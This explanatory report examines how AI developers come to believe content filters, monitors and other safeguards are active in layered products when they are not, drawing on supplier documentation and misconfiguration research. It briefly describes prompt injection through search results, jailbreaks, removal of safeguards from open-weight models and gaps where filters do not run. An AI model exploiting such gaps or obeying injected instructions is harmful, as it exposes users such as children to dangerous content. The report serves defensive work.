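# Mistaken Beliefs About Which Safety Controls Are Active in Layered AI Systems

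## The layers of an AI application and the safeguards each can hold

An AI application is a product that passes a person's input to a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, and uses the output. Few companies that sell one make every part of it. One company trains the model, another may host it, and the product's developer adds its own code and often some ready-made software in between. Any of these parts, or layers, can hold safeguards, which are measures to prevent or limit harm from the system. A safeguard is active if it runs on a given request and can act on it. Developers are sometimes wrong about which safeguards are active. A safeguard can appear in a supplier's documentation, or in the developer's own configuration file, without being active.

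Different companies usually build the different layers of an AI application. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and most of their developers did not make the model themselves. The survey describes a chain of dependencies from the model provider through the orchestration platform and the agent builder to the final deployment. It warns that regulators and buyers who read only the model's documentation risk being falsely reassured.

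An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program uses to call another. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. Tools are functions outside the model, such as a web search, that other software runs when the model outputs a request for them. Context is all the text the model receives for one reply, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any tool results.

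### One request through a homework helper

Imagine a homework helper for thirteen-year-olds. A student who is building a model volcano asks what else to mix with vinegar for a bigger reaction. Most answers are harmless. Bleach is not, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The question takes this route:

app → gateway → orchestration framework → hosting platform → model → orchestration framework → search tool → orchestration framework → hosting platform → model → back through the layers to the app

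The app attaches a system prompt and the conversation so far. The gateway is software that routes, logs or checks requests on their way to a model. It can apply request limits and identity checks of the kind Red Hat's *Navigating secure AI deployment* describes. The request then goes to the orchestration framework, also called an agent framework, which runs multi-step work. The framework assembles the context and calls the hosting platform, the service that runs the model and returns its output. The model first outputs a request for a web search. The framework runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the platform again, and this time the model outputs an answer for the student.

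One question has therefore produced two calls to the model, and the second included text from a web page that neither the student nor the homework company wrote. The gateway in this design is in front of the framework, so the question and the final answer pass through it but the search results do not. Another developer might put the gateway between the framework and the hosting platform, where both model calls would pass through it, though the two designs look much the same on a slide.

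| Layer | Who typically runs it | Safeguards it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| App | The homework company | System prompt, content filter, approval screen, suspension of users |
| Gateway | The homework company or a vendor | Access checks, request limits, content filter |
| Orchestration framework | The homework company, using a vendor's or open-source software | Tool permissions, checks between steps, pauses for approval |
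| Hosting platform | The model's developer, a cloud company or the homework company | Input and output filters, account-level abuse monitoring |
| Model | Its developer trains it; the hosting platform runs it | Trained refusals |
| Tool | A third party or the homework company | Access limits, sandbox, the tool's own filter |

Simple products have fewer layers. The simplest, according to Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI, only pass the user's text to the model through an API. Larger products can divide the work more finely than the table does. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, distinguishes between the organisation that trains a model, the one that serves it and the one that supplies the computing infrastructure. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) calls for exactly one accountable party per component, but this is a principle for assigning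 duties, not a description of how most products work today.

A single company can also fill several roles. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software in its ChatGPT Agent, so it can in principle coordinate safeguards across them. They contrast this with HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of the platform, and the businesses cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. The homework company is in much the same position as HubSpot's customers.

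### Kinds of safeguard and what they can do

Some safeguards can block a request or the model's answer, while others can only steer the model toward a better answer. Account-level monitoring often takes effect after the student has read the reply.

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. The tendency is stored in the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so every unmodified copy of the model has it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this kind of training as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it. Refusal training does not add a separate program that could block the text if the model fails to refuse. People can also remove the tendency with further training. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety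 Report, notes that people have modified numerous open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to disable their safeguards.

Trained behaviour can also depend on context. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries for users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor. This is useful for a homework helper, but the vinegar question doesn't indicate the student's age. Unless the app or the platform does, a developer has little reason to count on those boundaries.

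System prompts can steer a model but cannot force it to comply. The homework company can write that the user is thirteen and that answers must not include dangerous mixtures, and this will usually help. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* calls such instructions potentially "highly effective" but warns that the model may fail to follow them and that a motivated attacker may get round them. This weakness is built into current language models, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If the search returns a page containing hostile instructions, they sit in the same context as the company's own. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

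A content filter is a separate classifier or word list that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. Nearly any layer outside the model can hold one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls separate classifiers standard for frontier models, but that describes how the leading developers deploy their own models. A homework company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets the model's trained refusals but has to add any filter itself.

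Filters also differ in which text they inspect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that sits between the user and the model and checks only prompts. Google Cloud's configurable filters check only responses, so they would examine the answer about vinegar but not the question. Google Cloud describes these filters as robust against jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals, because the filters are independent of the model.

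Safeguards do not always block what they detect. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, compared three ways of handling a harmful prompt: returning a fixed refusal, letting the prompt through with a cautionary system prompt, and rewriting harmful output afterwards. The fixed refusal made responses safer but left more users without a useful reply, and the other two did best overall. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that can add instructions to the system prompt when they detect a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. They stop the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases. So a developer who knows that a classifier is running may still not know whether it stops the response or adds instructions to the prompt.

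A classifier can change which model answers. According to the news report *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust-based AI access*, certain requests to Claude Fable 5 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

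Account-level abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests and mostly acts after the fact, through warnings or account closures. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking single requests is not enough because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so detecting it requires stored data. The homework helper is harder to monitor because the account that the model supplier sees normally belongs to the company and covers every student. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets developers choose whether to pass on hashed user identifiers, which it says help the supplier pinpoint violations. Without these identifiers, it is hard to tell whether a series of suspicious requests comes from one student who keeps trying or from many who are each just curious.

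Tool permissions and sandboxes limit what the system can do, whatever the model writes. A permission might restrict the search tool to a list of educational sites. A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps the code inside it from reaching other systems. Both can block an action, but neither would stop the student from seeing a sentence about bleach. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for 9 of the 30 agents they studied. For another 9, they found no documented guardrails (the usual product name for a configurable set of checks). They relied on public information and did not test the products, so some may have undocumented safeguards.

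Human approval blocks an action until a person agrees to it. In the same survey, some browser agents asked for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as payments and logins. Whether a person can approve an action may also depend on how the user accesses the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task stops. The protection also depends on who gives the approval. If the homework helper shows its approval screen to the student, the thirteen-year-old whom the safeguard is meant to protect makes the decision.

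### Four questions for any safeguard

To establish that a safeguard is active, a developer needs separate answers to four questions:

1. Does it exist in this product?
2. Is it switched on here, in this deployment?
3. Does it cover this request path, meaning the particular endpoint, model, agent, tool and streaming mode that the request uses?
4. What happens when it fails?

If the homework helper's filter times out, the app can show the student the unchecked answer, which is called failing open, or withhold the answer, which is called failing closed. Failing closed is safer for children, but an overloaded filter can then make the whole product unavailable, which is why developers are tempted to have it fail open.

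Confirming that a safeguard exists is easily mistaken for confirming that it is on, what it covers and how it behaves when it fails. Say the homework company builds on Claude, and an engineer preparing the launch reads Anthropic's page of safeguards for API customers. The page lists additional safety filters, which are free, real-time tools to help detect potentially harmful prompts. The engineer writes in the launch document that Anthropic moderates harmful prompts in real time. But according to the same page, customers have to contact Anthropic to enable these filters, and nobody at the company has done so. The entry also doesn't mention the model's answers or describe what happens if the filters fail. Other Anthropic safeguards may well be running, but these filters are not, and a colleague who later reads the launch document will see the claim stated as fact, with no sign that it rests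 on a product description.

### Five errors, and a different problem

Mistaken beliefs of this kind fall into five types.

- Wrong existence: the product does not contain the safeguard at all. Anthropic describes comparing uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material on its first-party products. A developer who expects the same check on pictures that students upload to the homework helper needs separate evidence for it.
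- Wrong place: the safeguard exists, but in a different layer from the one the developer has in mind. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted for approved partners. Anyone who credits those protections to the model itself will expect them to follow it everywhere.
- Wrong scope: the safeguard runs, but on other requests or on other parts of this one. Actions in HubSpot's Breeze require approval by default, while agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.
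- Wrong state: the safeguard is in the right place but is off, has failed open, or can only watch. OpenAI ran one of its tests of Astra with safeguards in "observation-only mode". That is a sensible setting for an experiment, and a safeguard left that way in a live product would fill its logs and stop nothing.
- Wrong persistence: the belief was correct until something changed. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, partly to detect misuse across sessions, and in September 2026 offered eligible customers zero retention until a replacement was ready. A customer who took up the offer could no longer assume that the earlier monitoring still applied.

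Documents go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and according to a June 11 changelog entry, a previous version described the initial form of one set of safeguards. A developer who saved a copy on launch day had an outdated account of those safeguards by the end of the week.

All five errors concern whether a safeguard is active, not how well an active one performs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the usual trade-off for a classifier between false positives (flagging harmless content) and false negatives (missing harmful content). Trained refusals also vary in effectiveness. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that attackers with ten tries could still carry out prompt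 injection about half the time. Better training or a better classifier can improve such figures, but neither will help a homework helper whose filter nobody has enabled.

The two problems can look identical to the student, since a harmful answer may mean that the filter missed it or that no filter ran. A refusal is ambiguous too. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states its main finding. Because of this overlap, if a developer tests a product by typing in something obviously dangerous, the model will probably decline by itself, and the developer may attribute the refusal to a filter that is not running.

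## How developers come to believe a missing safeguard is there

Developers may believe in a missing safeguard because the model itself refused a request and they thought a filter had blocked it. They may also know a model from its chat app and expect the API to behave the same way, assume that a supplier's general safety claims apply to a particular product, or think an optional feature is on by default. Others may test one request path and assume the rest are protected in the same way, or assume that another company has already added the safeguard.

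### A refusal taken as proof of a filter

A short calculation shows how little a refusal reveals. Suppose an engineer at the homework company thinks it equally likely that the filter is on or off. Suppose also that the model by itself refuses 91.5% of the test prompts, which was GPT-6 Astra's rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, and that the filter stops everything when it runs. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the filter is on after one refusal:

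P(on | refusal) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.915) ≈ 0.52

One refusal raises the engineer's confidence that the filter is active from 50% to 52%. Ten in a row, if they are independent, raise it to 71%. But people doing a quick check tend to type blunter prompts than jailbreaks. If the model refuses 99% of those by itself, ten refusals raise it to only 53%. Real filters also miss some prompts, which makes a refusal even weaker evidence.

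In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) describe a related misunderstanding at Microsoft. They interviewed 26 people who worked on products containing language models, mostly engineers, managers and data scientists. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees, including anyone who had contributed to a repository with language-model code, and received 332 responses. Of these, 182 covered the section on language models. In the survey, 44.2% had adopted "extensive guardrails", and nearly all of them found the guardrails at least somewhat useful.

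The guardrails in the paper include format checks on replies as well as block lists and jailbreak classifiers, so this figure is not the share of products with an active content filter. The respondents were volunteers from a single company, and fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied. The survey also asked what people had adopted but did not check whether they understood it correctly.

Drawing on interviews, Nahar and colleagues write that guardrails occasionally create a "false sense of security". Their example is an engineer, P11, who described three levels of guardrail. The first was the model itself, which P11 said was already "censored" when the team got it. The second was the system prompt, with instructions such as not to answer legal or medical questions. The third was a set of policy filters on the input and output. Nahar and colleagues consider only the third a real guardrail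 and say that P11 was wrong to count the model as one.

This is too harsh in one respect. Trained refusals do reduce harm, and a model that declines to recommend mixing bleach with vinegar protects the student, whatever the refusal is called. The quoted remarks don't show that P11 expected the model to refuse every time.

Developers who count training, the system prompt and the filter as three guardrails can easily mistake a model's tendency to behave safely for an enforced barrier. Three independent barriers that each stopped 90% of harmful requests would let through one request in a thousand. But training and the system prompt both work through the same model, so a jailbreak that overcomes one may well overcome the other. Only the filter can block text that the model has already written. If somebody switches it off, the team will think it has two guardrails left, although neither can stop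 a harmful answer from reaching the student. The paper gives no count of the other interviewees who reasoned like P11.

### Claims, options and settings

Suppliers often describe their safety work in general terms. An engineer who reads that separate classifiers are standard for frontier models might wrongly assume that an app built on a well-known open-weight model includes a classifier.

A familiar or official source makes this kind of reading more tempting. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) quotes a programmer from an earlier study who had overlooked a decades-old danger in strcpy, a C function for copying text. The programmer explained that because the function belongs to the standard library, "developers will assume it's OK to use". Oliveira and colleagues add that people who call such a function may act as if they were outsourcing its security.

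Developers mistake optional features for defaults in a similar way, as in the entry about Anthropic's filters in the homework company's launch document. A clearer warning on the supplier's page might have prevented that error, but warnings have often failed. The documentation for urllib, a Python module for fetching web pages, once warned in a bright pink box that the module did not check the certificates of secure sites. In 2012, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, by Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, reported that even high-security applications routinely used urllib.

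In a more surprising case from the same study, programmers turned a check off while trying to turn it on. When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate. The program should check that a trusted authority signed the certificate, directly or through a chain of other authorities, and that the name in it matches the site the program meant to reach. Without the name check, an attacker with a genuine certificate for any website can impersonate a payment company.

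Amazon's PHP library for sending customers' payment details relied on a tool called cURL to check the signatures and the name on a site's certificate. cURL had one option for each check. The signature option took true or false. The name option took a number, where 1 required the certificate to contain some name and 2, the default, required that name to match the site. Amazon's code set both options to true. For the name option, cURL silently converted true to 1 and stopped comparing the names. It would have compared them if the code had left that option unset.

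PayPal introduced the same fault while repairing another. An earlier version of its library had set both options to false. The version of April 27, 2012 set both to true, which restored the check on signatures but still did not match the names. Georgiev and colleagues worked mainly from tests and code, so they had to infer what the programmers believed. The inference is strong in PayPal's case because the change makes little sense unless somebody wanted the checks on and thought it would turn them on.

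The paper describes cURL's interface as "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), replying on cURL's mailing list under the paper's title, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, took the remark to be based entirely on this one three-valued option. If he was right, a single confusing option was enough to break the libraries of two large payment companies.

Software can also discard a setting without any message. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, built a tool that works out from a program's source code which values each setting accepts. They then entered unacceptable values on purpose and recorded what happened. In one commercial storage system and six open-source servers they found 743 bad reactions:

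| Reaction to a wrong setting | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed the setting without notice | 378 |
| Ignored the setting without notice | 221 |
| Failed a functional test without identifying the setting | 83 |
| Stopped early without identifying the setting | 35 |
| Crashed or hung | 26 |

Silent changes and silent disregard made up about 81% of the total. Squid, a web proxy, treated every value except "on" as off for its yes-or-no settings, so an administrator who wrote "yes" or "enable" had turned the feature off. In PostgreSQL, a database, one setting had no effect unless another was also on. A hosting platform for AI models could mislead developers in the same way if a filter's sensitivity threshold did nothing until the developer enabled the filter separately. The researchers chose the values themselves, so the counts cover ways the software can mislead people, not how often people enter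 wrong values.

Xu and colleagues partly blame software makers who dismiss wrong settings as "users' faults". A developer of the directory server OpenLDAP learned that a value above an undocumented limit crashed the server, but refused to change the code or the manual. The developer saw no bug because the value was invalid. Squid's developers fixed the problems reported to them immediately. Across all seven systems, developers had confirmed or fixed 317 of the 378 cases in which the software silently changed a setting by the time of publication, but only 4 of the 221 cases in which it ignored one.

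Safer defaults protect people who never change a setting. Since April 2023, Amazon's S3 storage service has blocked public access to new buckets (its containers for files) unless the owner allows it, though existing buckets kept their old settings. Defaults help less when people change the settings, as the programmers at Amazon and PayPal did when they overrode cURL's safe default.

### The path tested and the path in use

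A developer who has used a supplier's chat app for months knows roughly what it will refuse, and may expect the same refusals from the API. But even if both use the same model, the app can have a system prompt, filters and monitoring that an API customer has to add or request.

Java's library for secure connections had a similar problem. Its higher-level interfaces checked site names automatically, but a lower-level interface skipped the check without an error unless the program had filled in a particular field. The only explanation was deep inside a reference guide. Georgiev and colleagues thought the safer interfaces made the confusion worse. A programmer who had seen the library check names in one project had some reason to expect the same in the next.

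A successful test can mislead even when the interface stays the same. To test each program, Georgiev and colleagues diverted its connections to a simulated attacker that presented several certificates. Some were self-signed, so no authority vouched for them. Another was genuine but belonged to a different site. A program with Amazon's settings would reject the self-signed certificates, because it still checked signatures, but accept the genuine certificate for the wrong site. A programmer who tried only a self-signed certificate would have seen the attack fail and concluded that certificate checking was on.

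The homework company could make the same mistake with its gateway. An engineer sends a dangerous question, the gateway blocks it, and the team records that a filter covers the app. The test correctly showed that the filter is active on that path, but the search results never pass through the gateway, and photos may also go unchecked if the filter handles only text. If the app displays answers word by word as the model produces them, a filter that waits for the complete answer will act after the user has already seen it.

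Users can send data by routes that nobody has tested. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studies the use of language models in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. One participant reported that employees had forwarded data to private email accounts to get round the organisation's safeguards and use ChatGPT. Anyone who checked only the official route would have found the safeguards working.

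The study also found a gap between the safeguards participants advocated and those they had deployed. For example, participants proposed fine-tuning a model, but none had done it. The researchers did not ask whether anyone believed an undeployed safeguard was running, so the gap does not measure false belief. It does suggest one way such a belief could start, because people can easily remember a safeguard as built when their team only discussed it at length.

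### Everyone expects someone else to act

Developers who know that their app has no filter may still assume that the platform has one. The platform's staff may assume that each customer adds a filter suited to its users. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they can leave a student using the app with no filter.

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems to study how they think about their share of responsibility. The participants came from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They readily acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but nearly always saw dealing with it as somebody else's job, usually outside their own team.

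Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Large systems would be hard to build without modularity, but a programmer who doesn't need to look inside a component has little occasion to find out which safeguards it lacks.

One participant had built machine translation demos from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project. He also left biased translations to the engineers who would use his work, reasoning that anyone in the field would know about bias. He said final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. He may have been right about the client's duty, but he was relying on a guess about what a competent engineer would know, and no client had told him that it had dealt with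 the problem.

Another participant had to fill in a privacy questionnaire because his team wanted to use an existing dataset. Some questions were about storage security, and he complained that a research or engineering team would not know the answers because they depended on IT support and configuration. Such forms can produce false beliefs even when everyone is honest. If the person filling one in writes down what the IT department normally does, the next reader will take it as a fact about this system.

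The Widder and Nafus interviews were about harm in general, and the preprint came out in September 2022, before most of today's products built on language models. They show how responsibility can go unclaimed between companies, but they don't show that anyone wrongly believed a particular safeguard was active. In one exception, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company said someone from the company had met most of its current customers in person, though he added that this "doesn't scale".

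More recent work applies the same concern to current AI systems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus as saying that companies may take responsibility only for the components they directly control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may be unaware of risks from further up the chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise they have created a risk; or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. For example, a gateway may work as designed but sit in the wrong place to check search results. No supplier then has anything to disclose, and only the homework company could discover the gap.

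*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how few standards of practice and little robust record-keeping across the chain can make it hard to trace where a failure occurred, and how each company can plausibly redirect blame to another. The paper's argument is about accountability, and it doesn't estimate how often safeguards are missing. Poor records also matter before a failure, because a developer who wants to know whether a supplier's filter is running may have nothing to consult.

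Divided ownership can also keep a fix from reaching the developers who need it. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java package, did not check site names, a fault that version 4 corrected. Georgiev and colleagues found that two popular web-services packages, Axis 2 and XFire, still shipped with version 3 several years later. A developer using either package could read that HttpClient had fixed the fault and still be running the faulty version inside it. In an AI product, an orchestration framework that keeps calling an old endpoint could cause the same confusion.

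Even within one company, a team may depend on a component that it cannot inspect. An engineer in the study by Nahar and colleagues said that another team owned the infrastructure her team used for evaluation. Nobody on her team fully understood it, and problems were frequent. Sometimes the dashboard had no data for the past two weeks, and they had to find somebody to ask. An empty dashboard is noticeable, but a filter that stopped running two weeks ago might leave the product looking exactly as it did before.

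Assigning every component to one owner, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, can also cause problems. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) interviewed six people who run computer systems, then analysed survey responses from 221 current and former operators. When asked what had contributed to misconfigurations they had come across, 78.7% named lack of knowledge, 76.9% named sole responsibility and 73.3% named insufficient quality assurance.

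This is consistent with Widder and Nafus, whose participants passed responsibility along until nobody had it, because in both situations nobody checks the work. One person with sole charge of a filter can wrongly believe for a year that it is on if nobody else looks. Dietrich and colleagues recommend having a second person review sensitive changes, which still allows for one accountable owner.

### Confidence and experience

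A reviewer who doubts an entry in the launch document will probably ask the engineer who wrote it. Experiments on programmers suggest that the engineer's answer should not settle the matter, even if the engineer is experienced and sure of it.

Oliveira and colleagues gave 109 developers (70 professionals and 39 students) six short programming puzzles each. Four of the puzzles contained a function with a "blindspot", a security risk that its users are likely to overlook, and the other two contained harmless functions. The researchers told participants only that the study was about how developers interpret and reason about code, to avoid prompting them to look for security risks.

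In one puzzle, a web application used a function to change the date on a server. The function passed whatever text it received straight to the operating system. If the text was a date followed by a shutdown command, the server would change its date and then shut down. Developers had to choose the true statement from five options, and the correct one was that the function might do more than change the date.

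Developers were less likely to answer correctly when a puzzle contained a blindspot (p < 0.001). Yet they were about equally confident in both cases, and they did not rate the blindspot puzzles as harder, less clear or less familiar. Years of programming and self-rated technical skill did not predict who would do better. Tests of reasoning, memory and processing speed did not predict it either, although many participants had incomplete data on those tests.

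The effect came mainly from functions that read and write data, and from puzzles with more complicated code. Accuracy was similar with and without a blindspot for cryptographic and text-handling functions, so the experiment doesn't show that developers misjudge every kind of security function. It also found no difference in confidence, but that doesn't prove there was none. The main result held up when Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 129 new developers and 22 Python APIs. They reported a more pronounced effect than in Java in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*.

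Experience seems to make people warier. Dietrich and colleagues asked operators whether they trusted all their tools and equipment, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Those with less than a year in the job averaged 0.40, and those with more than 20 years averaged −1.03. The comparison with Oliveira and colleagues is loose because these were operators, not programmers. People who distrust their tools in general can still miss a particular fault on the screen.

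Operators in the interviews said misconfigurations came to light through incidents, by accident, or during audits. One was tracing worm-infected Windows machines when he realised that a print server also ran Windows and had not been updated for years. The server had presumably been printing without trouble until then. Similarly, a missing content filter can stay hidden because the rest of the product works.

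### How common the false belief is

No study has measured how many AI developers hold false beliefs about which safeguards are active. The survey by Nahar and colleagues gives a percentage for guardrail adoption, but its evidence of misunderstanding is one engineer's description. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* compares what practitioners advocated with what they deployed, and doesn't measure how many were wrong about which safeguards were active.

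A proper measurement would ask developers which safeguards run on a particular request path and then test that path. The questions would need to be specific. When Dietrich and colleagues asked 221 operators whether they had ever misconfigured something in a way that affected security, 170 said yes, and the number rose to 196 after the researchers listed twelve kinds of misconfiguration. Testing would still be necessary because even the higher figure leaves out undiscovered mistakes, and developers who still hold a false belief cannot report it as false.

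The older research is more useful for explaining why developers make these mistakes than for estimating how often they do. Georgiev and colleagues listed many broken programs, including a banking app and several shopping carts, but they examined selected software, so their list doesn't give an error rate for all developers. The causes still apply to AI because its suppliers offer optional features and default settings, as cloud and library suppliers do, and an AI product also contains parts that different companies own. A developer can misread a filter option in the same way that Amazon's programmers misread a cURL option.

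The comparison fails when someone tries to find the fault from outside. In early 2015, according to Dietrich and colleagues, more than 40,000 MongoDB databases were open to anyone on the internet, and one of them held millions of Mexican voting records. They could be counted because anyone who connects to a database without access control can read its contents. A file in a storage bucket is either public or private, and one request without a password usually shows which. The attack server in the certificate study also gave a clear result, because each program either connected or did not.

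Nobody can count missing content filters from a system's responses alone, because a model may refuse a request with no filter running, and an active filter may miss a harmful answer.

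## Checking what the model supplier's API includes

A developer who cannot tell from the replies whether a filter is running can at least find out which safeguards the supplier says it runs. The engineer needs to know exactly which model, endpoint and account the product uses, because a supplier's safeguards can differ between them. The engineer then reads the supplier's documentation and sorts each safeguard into one of three lists:

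1. safeguards the supplier applies to every call;
2. safeguards the developer has to switch on, request or build;
3. safeguards that exist only in the supplier's own consumer app.

Each entry should record which harms the safeguard covers, what it does when it detects one, and the date the engineer read the page. If the documentation is vague or two pages contradict each other, the engineer should treat the safeguard as missing until a test shows that it runs.

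For the homework helper, the lists for three large suppliers look like this:

| Supplier | Applied automatically | Developer must act | Documented for the supplier's own apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk checks on requests, currently enforced for biology and chemistry | Moderation API, user identifiers, teen safety policies | Age prediction, parental controls |
| Google | Blocks on child endangerment and a few other severe harms | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks | None listed on the safety-settings pages |
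| Anthropic | Classifiers on certain models, mainly for cybersecurity and biology | Additional safety filters, user identifiers, fallback to another model | Automatic fallback, matching of images against known abuse material |

None of the automatic safeguards clearly covers a thirteen-year-old asking what to mix with vinegar. Most of the documentation has no publication date, so the dates below are days when the text read as described.

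### OpenAI

On November 23, 2026, OpenAI described a classifier that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's organisation repeatedly reaches the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also act against a single user. It may delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks, and the user sees none of the answer if it fails them. For a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier, which it currently cannot unblock.

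OpenAI runs these checks itself, but they cover a narrow range of harms. It says it may currently restrict users over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and that the criteria may change. The guidance refers to OpenAI's work on advanced biological capabilities and gives no reason to expect a block on a question about household cleaners such as bleach and vinegar. The guidance describes the process only for GPT-5, but its sample code calls a newer model, gpt-6.1-terra. A company using the newer model would have to ask OpenAI whether the same process applies.

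The Moderation API is a separate, free classifier that the developer has to call. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* (August 24, 2026) recommends that developers use it or their own filter. Developers can also request moderation scores along with a generated answer, but the app needs its own code to withhold the answer when a score is too high.

Safety identifiers, OpenAI's equivalent of the hashed user identifiers that Anthropic accepts, are also optional. If the homework company doesn't send them, OpenAI may block the whole company because of one persistent student. The identifiers don't carry over between APIs, so a company that attaches them to text requests has to attach them to image requests separately. In August OpenAI told developers to put the identifier in a field called "user" when calling the Images API directly, but by late November it described that field as deprecated.

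OpenAI's guidance on protecting minors, *Build with child safety in mind* (August 19, 2026), leaves most of the work to the developer. It concentrates on child sexual abuse material and recommends that products with image uploads consider comparing uploaded images with databases of known material, using tools that the developer has to obtain. The Moderation API has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it covers only text, and OpenAI warns that the API is no substitute for dedicated detection. If the homework company accepts photos and relies on this category to check them, it has made an error of scope.

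OpenAI has also published safety policies that developers can use in products for teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists the six areas they cover:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

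The policy on dangerous activities comes closest to covering the volcano question. But the policies are text for prompts, and they have no effect until a developer builds them into the product. OpenAI offers them as a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards.

OpenAI described parental controls and age prediction as "product-level safeguards" when it released them. *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes how OpenAI's own products give the model different instructions for adults and teenagers. The principles in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) concern how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. The model's trained boundaries for under-18s may still apply over the API, but the homework company shouldn't assume that OpenAI is estimating its students' ages.

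### Google

Google's adjustable filters used to block by default. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced two new versions of Gemini 1.5 in September 2024, with names ending in -002. Google would still offer the filters for these models but would no longer apply them by default, so that developers could choose their own configuration. A team that had relied on the default could therefore lose its filtering just by changing the model name.

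Explicit settings did not guarantee the same behaviour after the upgrade. A developer posting as ChrisMICDUP on Google Cloud's forum reported sending one message, containing swearing and a death threat, to both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same code and settings. The older version stopped and gave high ratings for harassment and dangerous content. The newer one rated the message low or negligible in every category. A reply said the filters, which have no version numbers of their own and can change with the model, had probably changed. This was one developer's test of one message, but it is a good reason to repeat filter tests after an upgrade.

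Google's documentation was slow to reflect the new default. On March 3, 2025, more than five months after the announcement, Google's *Understand and use safety settings* still stated that the settings by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm, and it made no exception for newer models. The page was for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, so developers who followed the official instructions for that product could be wrong about the default.

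On November 4, 2025, Google's main guide to the Gemini API contained conflicting descriptions of the default safety settings. Google first wrote that the settings blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. Further down, it listed the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others, with separate rules for election-related content. A developer who read only the first description would have been wrong about all the newer stable models.

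By October 27, 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed Off as the single default for the extra filters on Gemini 2.5 and later. Google's stated reason was "the model's inherent safety", whereas in 2024 it had argued for leaving the choice to developers. The newer reason depends on trained refusals, so a developer who accepts the default relies mainly on the model's own behaviour.

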